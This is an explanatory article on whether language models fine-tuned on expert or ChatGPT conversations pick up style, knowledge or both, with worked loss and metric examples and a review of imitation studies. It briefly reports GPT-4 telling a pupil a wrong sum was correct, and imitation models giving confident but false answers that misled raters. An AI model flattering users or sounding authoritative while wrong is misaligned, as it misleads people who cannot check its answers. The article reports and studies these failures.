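# What language models learn from expert conversations: style, knowledge or both

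## What is the difference between sounding like an expert and knowing what an expert knows?

A large language model estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text, and writes by repeatedly picking a likely one. Developers can adapt a model to a profession by training it further on records of what professionals say, such as a doctor's answers to patients, a tutor's replies to pupils or a lawyer's advice to clients. After this training, the model may talk like the professional. Training may also give it the professional's knowledge and judgement, but this isn't guaranteed. The difference matters most to the people least able to check it, such as a pupil who can tell at once whether a tutor is kind but finds it much harder to judge whether the tutor's arithmetic is right.

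### How a model learns from a transcript

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the model huge amounts of varied text and it learns to predict each word from the words before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model.

A base model continues text rather than holding a conversation, so it can know a fact without presenting it as an answer. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on adapting models. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush's name and then ran on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base, answered in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his terms.

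Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most common way to adapt a pretrained model. A developer collects example responses to prompts and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. This takes much less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3, a family of open models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, the adaptation stages that include SFT. The ratio is about 130 to 1.

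In a tutoring transcript, the conversation up to the tutor's turn is the prompt, and the tutor's turn is the demonstration. Lambert explains that developers normally mask the prompt, so the model uses the pupil's words as context but is trained to predict only the tutor's.

Training works by pushing down a number called the loss. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, write the SFT loss as

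$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)$$

Here x is the conversation so far, y*ₜ is the word at position t of the demonstration, N is the number of words in it, and π is the probability the model gives that word with its current weights θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the expert's words. A word the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. At every position the model is given the expert's earlier words, even where it would have written something different. Pretraining uses the same loss, so turning the base model into a tutor means changing the data and the masking.

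The formula doesn't distinguish words that convey style from words that convey knowledge. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses an exchange from real online maths lessons in which a tutor asks for the value of 6 times 9 + 2 and the pupil answers 99. The right answer is 56. Suppose the demonstration reads: "Good try! Let's take it in two steps. 6 times 9 is 54, and adding 2 makes 56." Counting every word or number as one token and ignoring punctuation, the reply has eighteen tokens, and only two of them, 54 and 56, report results. A model that gives those two results a probability of 0.1 each and the other sixteen tokens 0.9 each has an average loss of 0.35 per token. So does a model that gives the results 0.9 each and the other tokens 0.68 each. A model that has the tutor's phrasing but is unsure of the arithmetic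 can therefore do as well on the training objective as one that has the arithmetic but would phrase the reply its own way.

The loss still depends on content. In the model that has mastered the phrasing, the two numbers account for nearly three quarters of the remaining loss, so further training can reduce the loss most by improving the prediction of those numbers. But the model could do this either by getting better at multiplication or by memorising that 54 follows "6 times 9 is", and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. It also penalises serious and minor errors equally. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models to summarise in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, criticised the objective for not distinguishing between making up a fact and picking the wrong one of several synonyms.

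Heimann and Jacob found that in a set of legal questions and answers, citation strings took up 81% of the weight in the training loss and the answers only 5%. When they gave each kind of text (answer, citation, surrounding prose) equal weight, a nine-billion-parameter model scored 0.76 on the facts it had trained on, compared with 0.65 under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 0.5 for guessing. Its recall of the citations barely changed. Both runs used the same demonstrations, so how much substance a model learns from an expert's text depends partly on how the loss is weighted.

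Like many fine-tuning experiments, this one uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to the model's layers. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it can cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 10,000 while matching or beating the quality of full fine-tuning.

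### Four replies to one mistake

The style of a response is its length, layout, word choice, tone and grammar. Its content is the facts, judgements and solutions it gives, which can be right or wrong. The replies below, all to the pupil who answered 99, vary in style and content independently.

| Reply | Manner | Arithmetic | Style measure | Correctness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good try! Let's take it in two steps. 6 times 9 is 54, and adding 2 makes 56." | expert | right | close to the expert | pass |
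| "Good try! Let's take it in two steps. 6 times 9 is 63, and adding 2 makes 65." | expert | wrong | close to the expert | fail |
| "Wrong. 6 times 9 is 54. Plus 2 is 56." | plain | right | far from the expert | pass |
| "Wrong. 6 times 9 is 63. Plus 2 is 65." | plain | wrong | far from the expert | fail |

The style measure stands for any score built from features such as sentence length, pronouns or words of encouragement. Replacing 54 with 63 and 56 with 65 changes none of these features, so the two kind replies get the same score. The correctness test only compares the final number with 56, so it cannot distinguish the kind correct answer from the curt correct one. A researcher who used only the style measure would rank the kind but wrong answer above the curt but correct one.

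Real models have produced both mismatches. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a conversation in which a pupil had said that 15 − 6 is 11. When asked only to be useful and caring, the model replied, "That's correct! Great job, 15 - 6 equals 11." Under different instructions, it wrote only, "Actually, the correct answer is 9." Leading models no longer make mistakes this basic, but the example is useful because any reader can check it, which is seldom true of a legal opinion or a diagnosis.

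Outside constructed examples, style and content usually change together. Lambert illustrates style by comparing a blunt reply and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply recommends practising the slides a few times, while the warm one recommends a single run-through and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. The advice differs as well as the tone, so a reader who prefers the warm reply might prefer it for either reason.

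### Why the right question is the hard case

All four replies in the table tell the pupil the answer. An experienced tutor might well have made a different conversational move. Linguists and education researchers use this term for what a turn does in a conversation, such as hinting or reassuring. Wang and colleagues worked with experienced maths teachers to list the moves available after a mistake, which include asking a question, giving a hint, simplifying the problem, showing a worked example and making a minor correction.

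Two replies can make the same move in different styles. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, people with no experience of maths tutoring wrote replies to the pupil who said 99. One began "no, incorrect" and another began "Nope, not quite! Let's take a look at it together", but both then asked the pupil for 6 times 9.

Moves and content are much harder to separate. Suppose a pupil is working out 6 × 9 + 2, and the tutor could ask either "What is 6 times 9?" or "What is 9 plus 2?" Both are short, polite questions with the same grammar, so a style measure would score them almost alike. A correctness test wouldn't distinguish them either, because neither contains a false statement or gives the answer, 56. But the first question directs the pupil to the right step, while the second encourages the pupil to add before multiplying.

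Choosing between them takes some mathematics and a guess about what went wrong, which isn't obvious here. Adding first would give 6 times 11, which is 66. The pupil said 99, which is 9 times 11, so the pupil may have added first and then multiplied by the wrong number, or may have been guessing. A tutor who explained the order of operations could be correcting a mistake the pupil never made. Asking for 6 times 9 is a way to find out.

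A model could therefore pick up a tutor's habit of asking questions, which is a matter of manner, without the skill of judging which question suits the pupil. Wang and colleagues have evidence that this judgement accounts for much of the value of an expert's reply. They broke the reply down into three decisions: what kind of error the pupil made, which strategy to use, and what the strategy is for. A transcript often shows the strategy but not how the expert read the error or why they chose that strategy. The researchers then had GPT-4 write replies with the experts' decisions, with no decisions supplied, or with decisions drawn at random from the same lists of options. Teachers compared each reply with the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means equally good. The averages were 0.83 with the experts' decisions, 0.51 with none and 0.26 with random ones, so decisions made without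 regard to the pupil led to worse replies than no decisions at all. Much of this judgement is tacit knowledge, which shows in what an expert does but which the expert cannot fully put into words.

Rubrics for grading tutors try to separate style, teaching moves and content, with mixed success. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, score each reply on eight dimensions. Tone and human-likeness are mostly style. Whether the tutor gives away the answer and whether the pupil can tell what to do next concern moves. Whether the tutor has spotted and located the mistake concerns content. They told their annotators to treat the eight as independent, but conceded that some of them are linked in practice. One dimension covers whether the tutor offers "correct and relevant guidance", which combines a move and its truth in a single mark. *Share your Screen and Talk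 to Gemini* (2026), a study of children using Google's Gemini while solving tasks in the programming language Scratch, has a code for factual correctness alongside those for tone and guidance, so a false number in a well-meant hint would show up in the coding.

Whether a reply counts as good depends on the rubric. Cho and colleagues redefined usefulness to favour replies that guide pupils to correct themselves over replies that give them the answer. By that definition, the reply in the table is weak, even though it is kind and its arithmetic is correct.

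### What the training might have changed

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on thousands of tutoring transcripts. When a pupil answers 99, the model now responds with encouragement, a well-chosen question and, eventually, the number 56. There are several possible explanations for this change.

A model fine-tuned on tutors' conversations may learn only their style. In that case, it picks up the tutors' warmth, response length and phrasing, but its mathematical ability stays the same. If the base model would answer that 6 times 9 is 63, the fine-tuned model will give the same wrong answer in a warmer tone.

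The model may also have learned content. The transcripts are full of worked sums, corrections and well-aimed questions, and by reproducing enough of them the model may have learned to solve problems or interpret pupils' errors in ways it couldn't before.

Fine-tuning on expert conversations may create neither the style nor the knowledge. The base model's pretraining text already included examples of patient teaching and multiplication tables, and fine-tuning may simply make the model use both whenever a pupil speaks. Lambert calls this the elicitation view of fine-tuning. The best-known related idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that fine-tuning selects a format for using it.

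These accounts can match on everything the finished model says to the pupil. They differ on what the base model could do beforehand, and a correct 56 is weak evidence about that because sums like this one are very common in pretraining text. The answer may also vary between aspects of the model's behavior. The same model could have learned its tone from the transcripts, its arithmetic from pretraining, and its choice of questions from some mixture of the two.

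## How is closeness to an expert's language measured?

Researchers use linguistic-feature alignment to measure how far a fine-tuned model has picked up a tutor's style. They collect replies from both, choose measurable features such as reply length or pronoun frequency, and calculate how closely the two sets match. Some measures are counts that can be done by hand, while others rely on additional language models. The measures often give conflicting results, so a finding can depend on which one the researcher chose.

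### Length and shared words

The simplest measures count the words in a reply, the questions it asks or the share of replies that contain a bulleted list, and they can detect large mismatches. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), several models played therapy clients after reading a transcript of the real client. Compared with the human clients' replies, those by Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were on average more than three times as long, and those by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 were a third as long. But matching the length proves little, because a model can write replies as long as a tutor's without writing anything a tutor would say.

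Overlap measures compare the words in two texts. The therapy-client experiment divided the number of different words that two speakers shared by the size of the smaller vocabulary. ROUGE, a family of scores first used to grade summaries, compares a text with a reference. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) explains two versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that both texts contain, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the number of matching words by the length of the model's text gives precision, dividing it by the length of the expert's text gives recall, and the usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that both texts contain, and METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

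The four replies to the pupil who answered 99 illustrate how overlap works. Suppose the expert wrote the reply that is both kind and correct: "Good try! Let's take it in two steps. 6 times 9 is 54, and adding 2 makes 56." If each number counts as a word, the other three replies score as follows against it.

| Reply | Words | Vocabulary overlap | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, wrong answer | 18 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
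| Curt, right answer | 10 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Curt, wrong answer | 10 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The kind reply with the wrong answer shares 16 of its 18 words with the expert's reply. The curt, correct reply shares 7 words, or 7/10 of its own and 7/18 of the expert's. Its two correct numbers raise its F1 score from 0.36 to 0.50, so content does affect the score. But, like the training loss, F1 gives "54" no more weight than "steps".

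Overlap also penalises a good reply that uses different words. BERTScore reduces this problem by using a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Nice attempt" can then score well against "Good try". But 63 can probably score well against 54 too, because both are numbers in the same place in otherwise identical sentences.

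A model can also get a high overlap score by memorising its training text. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) therefore reports how much a model's output overlaps with the author's training texts, where lower is better. For a tutoring model, the equivalent precaution is to compare its output with lessons it never trained on.

### Function words

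Language style matching (LSM) compares how often two speakers use function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "and" and "you", and ignores topic words. *Echoes of power* (2011), a study of how people with different amounts of power talk to each other, explains that function words have little meaning of their own and so mark style rather than content. It lists 451 of them in eight classes: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers. Studies of counselling and of language models often add negations as a ninth class.

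For each class, the score is

$$\text{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

where a and b are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to the class. If articles make up 6% of the expert's words and 8% of the model's, the score is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Dividing by the sum makes a given difference count for more in a rare class. Negations at 1% and 3% are also two points apart, but they score only 0.50. The overall score is the average across the classes.

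LSM works badly on short texts. If one reply contains a single quantifier and the other has none, that class scores 0. If neither has any, the fraction is 0/0, and programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the missing class counts as a perfect match. A tutor's turn may be only ten or twenty words long, so pooling many turns before calculating LSM is safer.

The measure also does not account for length, word order or truth. In the therapy-client experiment, Claude 3 tied for the best match with the real clients, at 0.89, even though its replies were three times too long.

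### Grammar across many texts

A model's averages can match an expert's even when its individual replies don't. Suppose a tutor alternates between three-word prompts and long explanations, and a model always writes something in between. Their average rates of pronouns and articles could be identical, but a reader could easily tell them apart after a few pages.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, compare whole distributions instead. They use 67 grammatical features that the linguist Douglas Biber listed in 1988, including the past tense and nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "explanation"). A program counts the features in each text, so every text becomes a list of 67 frequencies. The researchers then compare the human lists with the model's lists using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its squared form this is

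$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X, X) + \bar{k}(Y, Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X, Y)$$

X is the set of human texts and Y is the set of model texts. The function k gives the similarity of two texts, which is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards 0 as their features differ more. The bar means the average over all pairs. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two of a tutor's texts, 0.7 between two of the model's, and 0.5 between one of each. The result is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. A lower result means the model's language is closer to the tutor's. If the model wrote with the same mix of features as the tutor, the three averages would be equal apart from chance and the result would be close to zero.

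Nieth and colleagues had seven open models write in five registers, or varieties of language used in particular situations: spoken conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news. When they compared sets of 600 texts, two human sets from the same register were rarely more than about 0.0025 apart, and every model was further than that from the human texts in every register. The mismatch was much larger in conversation than in how-to articles. In conversation, all seven models wrote in a less involved, more informational way than people speak. In four of the five registers, they also varied less from text to text than people did, which increases MMD but would not show up in a comparison of averages.

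No model was closest in every genre. Alibaba's Qwen models did best on conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B, a Swiss open model, did best on academic and how-to writing. A good score for human-like language in general is therefore weak evidence that a model writes like a tutor. The comparison has to use tutoring transcripts, or one tutor's transcripts if the question is about that tutor. Short turns make this harder, because Biber's features only become stable at around 400 tokens, many times the length of a typical tutoring turn. Nieth and colleagues warn that the texts closest to human grammar may not be accurate.

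### Embeddings of style and meaning

An embedding is a vector that a neural network produces to represent a whole text. Researchers compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The network's training determines what the embedding captures. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, used two kinds of embedding. One places texts with similar meanings close together. The other, StyleDistance, places texts with similar styles close together regardless of topic, and was trained on 40 features such as formality, politeness and emoji.

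Separate embeddings for style and meaning help show whether a model differs from an expert in manner or in subject. But a meaning embedding will probably place "6 times 9 is 54" and "6 times 9 is 63" close together because they are about the same thing, even though only the first is correct.

MAUVE uses embeddings to compare two bodies of text. It sorts the embeddings into clusters, works out what share of each body falls into each cluster, and calculates how far the two sets of shares diverge. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the texts are closer. A model scores lower if it writes things the expert wouldn't or leaves out kinds of reply that the expert uses. The main drawback, as Nieth and colleagues point out, is that people can't interpret the embeddings. A developer can't tell from a low score whether the problem is sentence length, tone or topic.

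*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) tested how well such measures identify style. In each trial, a measure compared two candidate texts with a reference text and succeeded if it scored the correct candidate as closer. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Same author or someone writing in another genre | Same author or someone writing in the same genre | Model output with or without samples of the author's writing |
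|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| StyleDistance | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 96% | 81% | 68% |

The measures were much better at telling an email from a short story than at telling two short-story writers apart. A high score may therefore mean that a model sounds like tutors in general rather than like the tutor it trained on. When both candidates came from a model, which is the situation a developer faces, even the best measure was wrong about a third of the time.

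The language-model judge did best here, but its lead may depend on how researchers interpret the scores. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) compared 32 measures with people's ratings in ten languages. Once they had calibrated each measure to the human rating scale, simple overlap and embedding scores predicted the style ratings at least as well as the strongest judges. On style, combining measures worked roughly twice as well as using the best single measure. No measure worked well in every language.

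### Matching the expert or matching the pupil

All of these measures compare one text with another. If the second text is the pupil's rather than the expert's, the same formula measures convergence, which is how far a speaker matches their conversation partner's language. People do this largely without noticing.

Alignment with an expert and convergence on a partner can conflict. If a pupil types "idk 99??", a model that converges will also write something short and casual, while the tutor it is meant to imitate might use full sentences. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) found that the two measures moved in opposite directions when they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play the user, using 160,000 sessions between a mental health chatbot and its users. The model's MAUVE score against real users rose from 0.121 to 0.944, but its style matching with the chatbot fell from 0.716 to 0.699,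 compared with 0.714 for real users. The fall is small, but a researcher who measured only convergence would have concluded that fine-tuning made the model slightly less realistic.

Greater convergence in language doesn't necessarily indicate greater expertise. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) cites one study in which counsellors and clients matched each other's style more in better sessions, and another in which they matched it less.

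Models often converge on the other speaker's language more than people do. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) took everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had sixteen models replace one speaker from the sixth turn onwards. The models were Gemma 3 and Llama 3 in several sizes, each as a base model and as a chat version. The researchers compared each model's reply, the original human reply and a random line from the same collection with the preceding message. Averaged over the function-word classes, the models' replies were closer to that message than the random line was in 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The models also matched its length more closely than people did in 62.5% of combinations and reused more of its words in 79%. Chat versions generally converged less than base models.

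Some of that overshoot comes from the formula. The largest Llama base model used fewer quantifiers than people did, and most of the messages had no quantifiers, so replies without them matched automatically. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, uses a measure that corrects for a speaker's own habits:

$$\text{Conv} = P(\text{reply has the feature} \mid \text{message has it}) - P(\text{reply has the feature})$$

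If a tutor uses a negation in 20% of replies overall and in 27% of replies to messages that contain one, the score is the difference, 0.07. In real English conversations with ChatGPT, the model averaged 0.068 across the function-word classes. Its users averaged 0.035, about the same as people talking to each other. For common nouns, the model scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. The model converged more than its users in all eight languages Blevins studied, though the conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models.

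Durandard and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They collected 3,200 questions on medicine, finance and other topics, each answered by a person, ChatGPT and seven other models. The models' answers were closer to the questions in meaning than the human answers were, partly because they reused more of the questions' words, but further away in style. The style difference appeared only in the groups of longer questions, with median lengths of 43 and 71 words, and not in those with medians of 6 and 12 words, probably because such short questions don't contain much style to match.

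The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A chatbot can have a strong style of its own, far from the user's, and still shift a little towards the user when the user writes "not" or "never". Cosine similarity includes the chatbot's own style, while Blevins's measure subtracts it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Durandard and colleagues also checked whether each answer was closer in style to its own question than to other questions, and found no sign that the models adapted. But they looked at single answers, while Blevins looked at longer conversations.

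Convergence can also be measured as change over the course of a conversation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, tested whether the gap in sentence complexity between two speakers narrows as they talk. The gap narrowed in human conversations, but it did not narrow on any single measure in conversations between people and language models. A model that mirrored its user equally from the first turn to the last would show no convergence on this test, although it would by Blevins's measure.

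In one of that study's human datasets, people explain a board game to someone who doesn't know it. The explainers' sentences became simpler and more like their listeners' as the conversation went on. An expert's style therefore depends partly on the listener, so a fair comparison has the model and the expert reply to the same people, or at least similar ones.

### A floor and a ceiling

Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3 had a style matching score of 0.89 against the real therapy clients it was imitating. But two different clients played by Claude 3 scored 0.88 against each other, and two different human clients scored 0.85. Most of the 0.89 therefore seems to come from everyone speaking English in a therapy session.

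A researcher needs a floor and a ceiling to interpret a score. For a fine-tuned model, the floor is the base model's score on the same prompts. The ceiling is the score that a second sample from the same expert, such as held-out lessons, gets when compared with the first. The ceiling is below a perfect score because an expert's language varies from one sample to the next.

Splitting real data in this way also shows how much variation is due to chance. *GEMCo* (2026) describes a set of artificial German counselling conversations meant to stand in for confidential ones. The artificial counsellors and clients matched each other's style less than the real ones did, with a median of 0.768 compared with 0.794. The distance between the two distributions was 0.312, which is larger than chance would usually produce: resampling the real conversations against themselves gave a distance below 0.18 in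 95% of cases.

Comparing a similarity score with reference points can reverse the conclusion drawn from it. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) used prompts rather than fine-tuning to have a model write blog posts in the style of 50 real bloggers. The main measure was LUAR, an embedding trained to recognise authors. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 against each other, and posts by different bloggers scored 0.626. The model's posts scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the target blogger's with every prompt, so they were less like the target blogger's posts than a random blogger's were.

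*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), also by Sawant, gives the same reference points for a comparison of function words alone. Texts by the same blogger scored 0.742 and texts by different bloggers 0.695, while the model's texts scored from 0.741 to 0.761. The model's scores can't be evidence of imitation, although they are about as high as the same-blogger score or higher, because the model scored 0.741 even when the prompt contained nothing about the blogger.

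### The share of the gap closed

The floor and the ceiling can be combined with the fine-tuned model's score in a single figure, the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{fine-tuned model} - \text{base model}}{\text{expert} - \text{base model}}$$

A model that is no better than the base model gets 0%, and one that matches the expert gets 100%. The numbers below are invented.

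| Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Expert | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style matching with the expert | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Squared MMD from the expert (lower is closer) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 69% |
| Sums solved correctly | 40% | 43% | 90% | 6% |

In the first row, the model gained 0.12 out of a possible 0.20. The formula also works for distances, because both differences are then negative and the signs cancel. It works for tests of knowledge too, so a researcher can compare style and knowledge, although what the comparison proves depends on how the test is designed. In this example, the model moved most of the way towards the tutor's style but hardly at all towards the tutor's arithmetic.

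Going from 0.70 to 0.80 in style matching may be much easier than going from 0.80 to 0.90, so 60% on one measure isn't necessarily equivalent to 60% on another.

The percentage of the gap closed is also unreliable when the gap is tiny. With Sawant's unprompted model as the floor, giving the model five of the blogger's posts closed about 9% of the gap in LUAR (0.024 out of 0.272), though the margins of error are wide enough that the true figure could be zero. On function words, the same method gained 0.008 when the gap was only 0.001, or 800%. A researcher should check that the expert clearly beats the base model before dividing by the difference.

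The floor can also be too high if the prompt reveals the expert's style. Sawant used a language model to judge whether a generated post and a real one could be by the same person. It judged that they could 22% of the time when the prompt was a neutral summary of the topic with no information about the blogger, and 50% of the time when the prompt was the first sentence of the blogger's own post. Tutoring transcripts can cause the same problem, because the prompt for each reply normally includes the tutor's earlier turns. By the tenth turn, a base model has nine examples of the tutor's style, so it is likely to score higher than on the first turn, leaving a smaller gap for fine-tuning to close.

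## What did models trained to copy ChatGPT learn?

In early 2023, developers found they could build a chatbot cheaply by fine-tuning an open base model on ChatGPT's answers. These imitation models seemed almost as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one of them, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models had gained ChatGPT's abilities or only its style.

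The expert in this experiment is a chatbot, which is easier to study than a human expert because researchers can ask it the same question twice and give it the same tests as its imitators. The models are now very old, but few studies since have measured both style and knowledge as directly.

### Two kinds of imitation

Gudibande and colleagues used three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

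To train models to imitate ChatGPT broadly, the researchers gathered conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT, a website for sharing ChatGPT conversations. The prompts covered many subjects and languages. The researchers trained models on samples of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether more data helped.

For targeted imitation, the researchers chose one narrow skill, answering the questions in a test called Natural Questions. These are short factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. The researchers showed ChatGPT five sample questions with their answers and asked it for more of the same kind, then repeated this with different samples until it had produced 6,000. One sample question asked for the name of the bird in *The Lion King*, and the answer was "Zazu".

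About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. They saw two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and either chose one or called them equal. The researchers also ran three standard tests: Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But broad imitation did not improve the base model's score on any of the three tests, and more imitation data sometimes lowered it. Starting from a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores.

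### Most of the style, none of the facts

To measure style, the researchers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's, and used a second set of ChatGPT answers as a ceiling. The first five rows below are for the model trained on 150 million tokens of broad imitation data, and the last two are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The last column shows the share of the gap closed.

| Measure | Base model | Imitation model | ChatGPT | Share of gap closed |
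|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, broad imitation | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
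| Natural Questions, targeted imitation | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |

Broad imitation closed 77% to 100% of the style gap with ChatGPT, but the score for factual knowledge moved further from ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues don't give the size of the model in their style results, so the style and knowledge results may come from different models. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the 7-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern on Natural Questions. It scored 17 before imitation training, 10 after broad imitation and 22 after targeted imitation.

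The imitation models learned ChatGPT's confident tone first. After 20 million tokens, the model gave answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative 99% of the time, but it used a list in only half of the cases where ChatGPT did. The imitation models also wrote less toxic text as training went on, because they learned to decline in the way ChatGPT does.

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training a model by trial and error, but actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT and the imitation model both opened with an overview, listed several differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The imitation model wrote that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it actually has no critic, and the researchers judged the whole answer wrong. A reader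 new to the subject would have had little reason to prefer one answer to the other.

The model may have fallen from 20 to 15 on Natural Questions without losing knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues think the conversational training data conflicted with what the tests require. They scored Natural Questions by exact match, so if the correct answer is "Zazu", a friendly paragraph about Zazu may not count as correct.

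*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear, more recent example of this. In that experiment, ten AI agents each fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA. One of the models scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give about 25%, and it had left the required last line off 1,504 of its 1,584 answers. A negative share of the gap closed could come from the same kind of format mismatch, so the safer conclusion about the 2023 models is that broad imitation showed no sign of adding facts.

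### What targeted imitation changed

Gudibande and colleagues headed one part of their paper "Imitation Models Learn Style, Not Content", but that heading doesn't cover the result in the last row of the table. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 22, above the larger model's score before imitation training. The targeted demonstrations came from ChatGPT and were used in the same training method as the others, but they were all examples of the skill on the test.

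It is less clear what the targeted models learned. They may have learned to give short answers, or to recall facts that were already in the base model. Or they may have learned new facts from the 6,000 answers, but so few answers can cover only a small part of Wikipedia, and the test used other questions.

The researchers describe the test inconsistently, which makes this harder to settle. The main text says the prompt included three example questions, but the caption of the results table says it included none. Without examples to show that the answer should be a name or a date, a base model may ramble, and some of the gain from 20 to 27 would then come from learning the format.

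The researchers also had reservations about their results. They didn't know what ChatGPT had trained on, so it may have seen some of the test questions, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate the gap. They used only supervised fine-tuning, and suggested that a developer might get further by having the stronger model judge the weaker one's answers. They also collected their data in simple ways, and the models might have learned more from carefully chosen prompts. Later attempts to copy worked-out reasoning support that last point. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model trained on long reasoning traces scored 66.7 on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 21.7 for NVIDIA's own chat model answering without reasoning.

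How much of a gap fine-tuning can close also depends on what caused it. ChatGPT and LLaMA had different pretraining, and Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from its own. Huang and colleagues compared their models with a chat version that NVIDIA had built from the same base model, so the pretraining was identical. Their best model closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 tests of ability. Some of that improvement also came from learning format, because NVIDIA had never trained the base model to end its answers. The result doesn't contradict the 2023 one, since fine-tuning had much less missing knowledge to make up for.

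### Why the raters missed it

The crowd workers had little time and no special expertise, and Gudibande and colleagues think that the fluent, confident answers misled them. The design of the comparison probably contributed too. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't check them reliably, so the raters never judged answers in one of the areas where imitation had failed to help. The 70% figure also counts ties, so any raters who called two answers equal because they couldn't tell them apart raised the imitation model's score.

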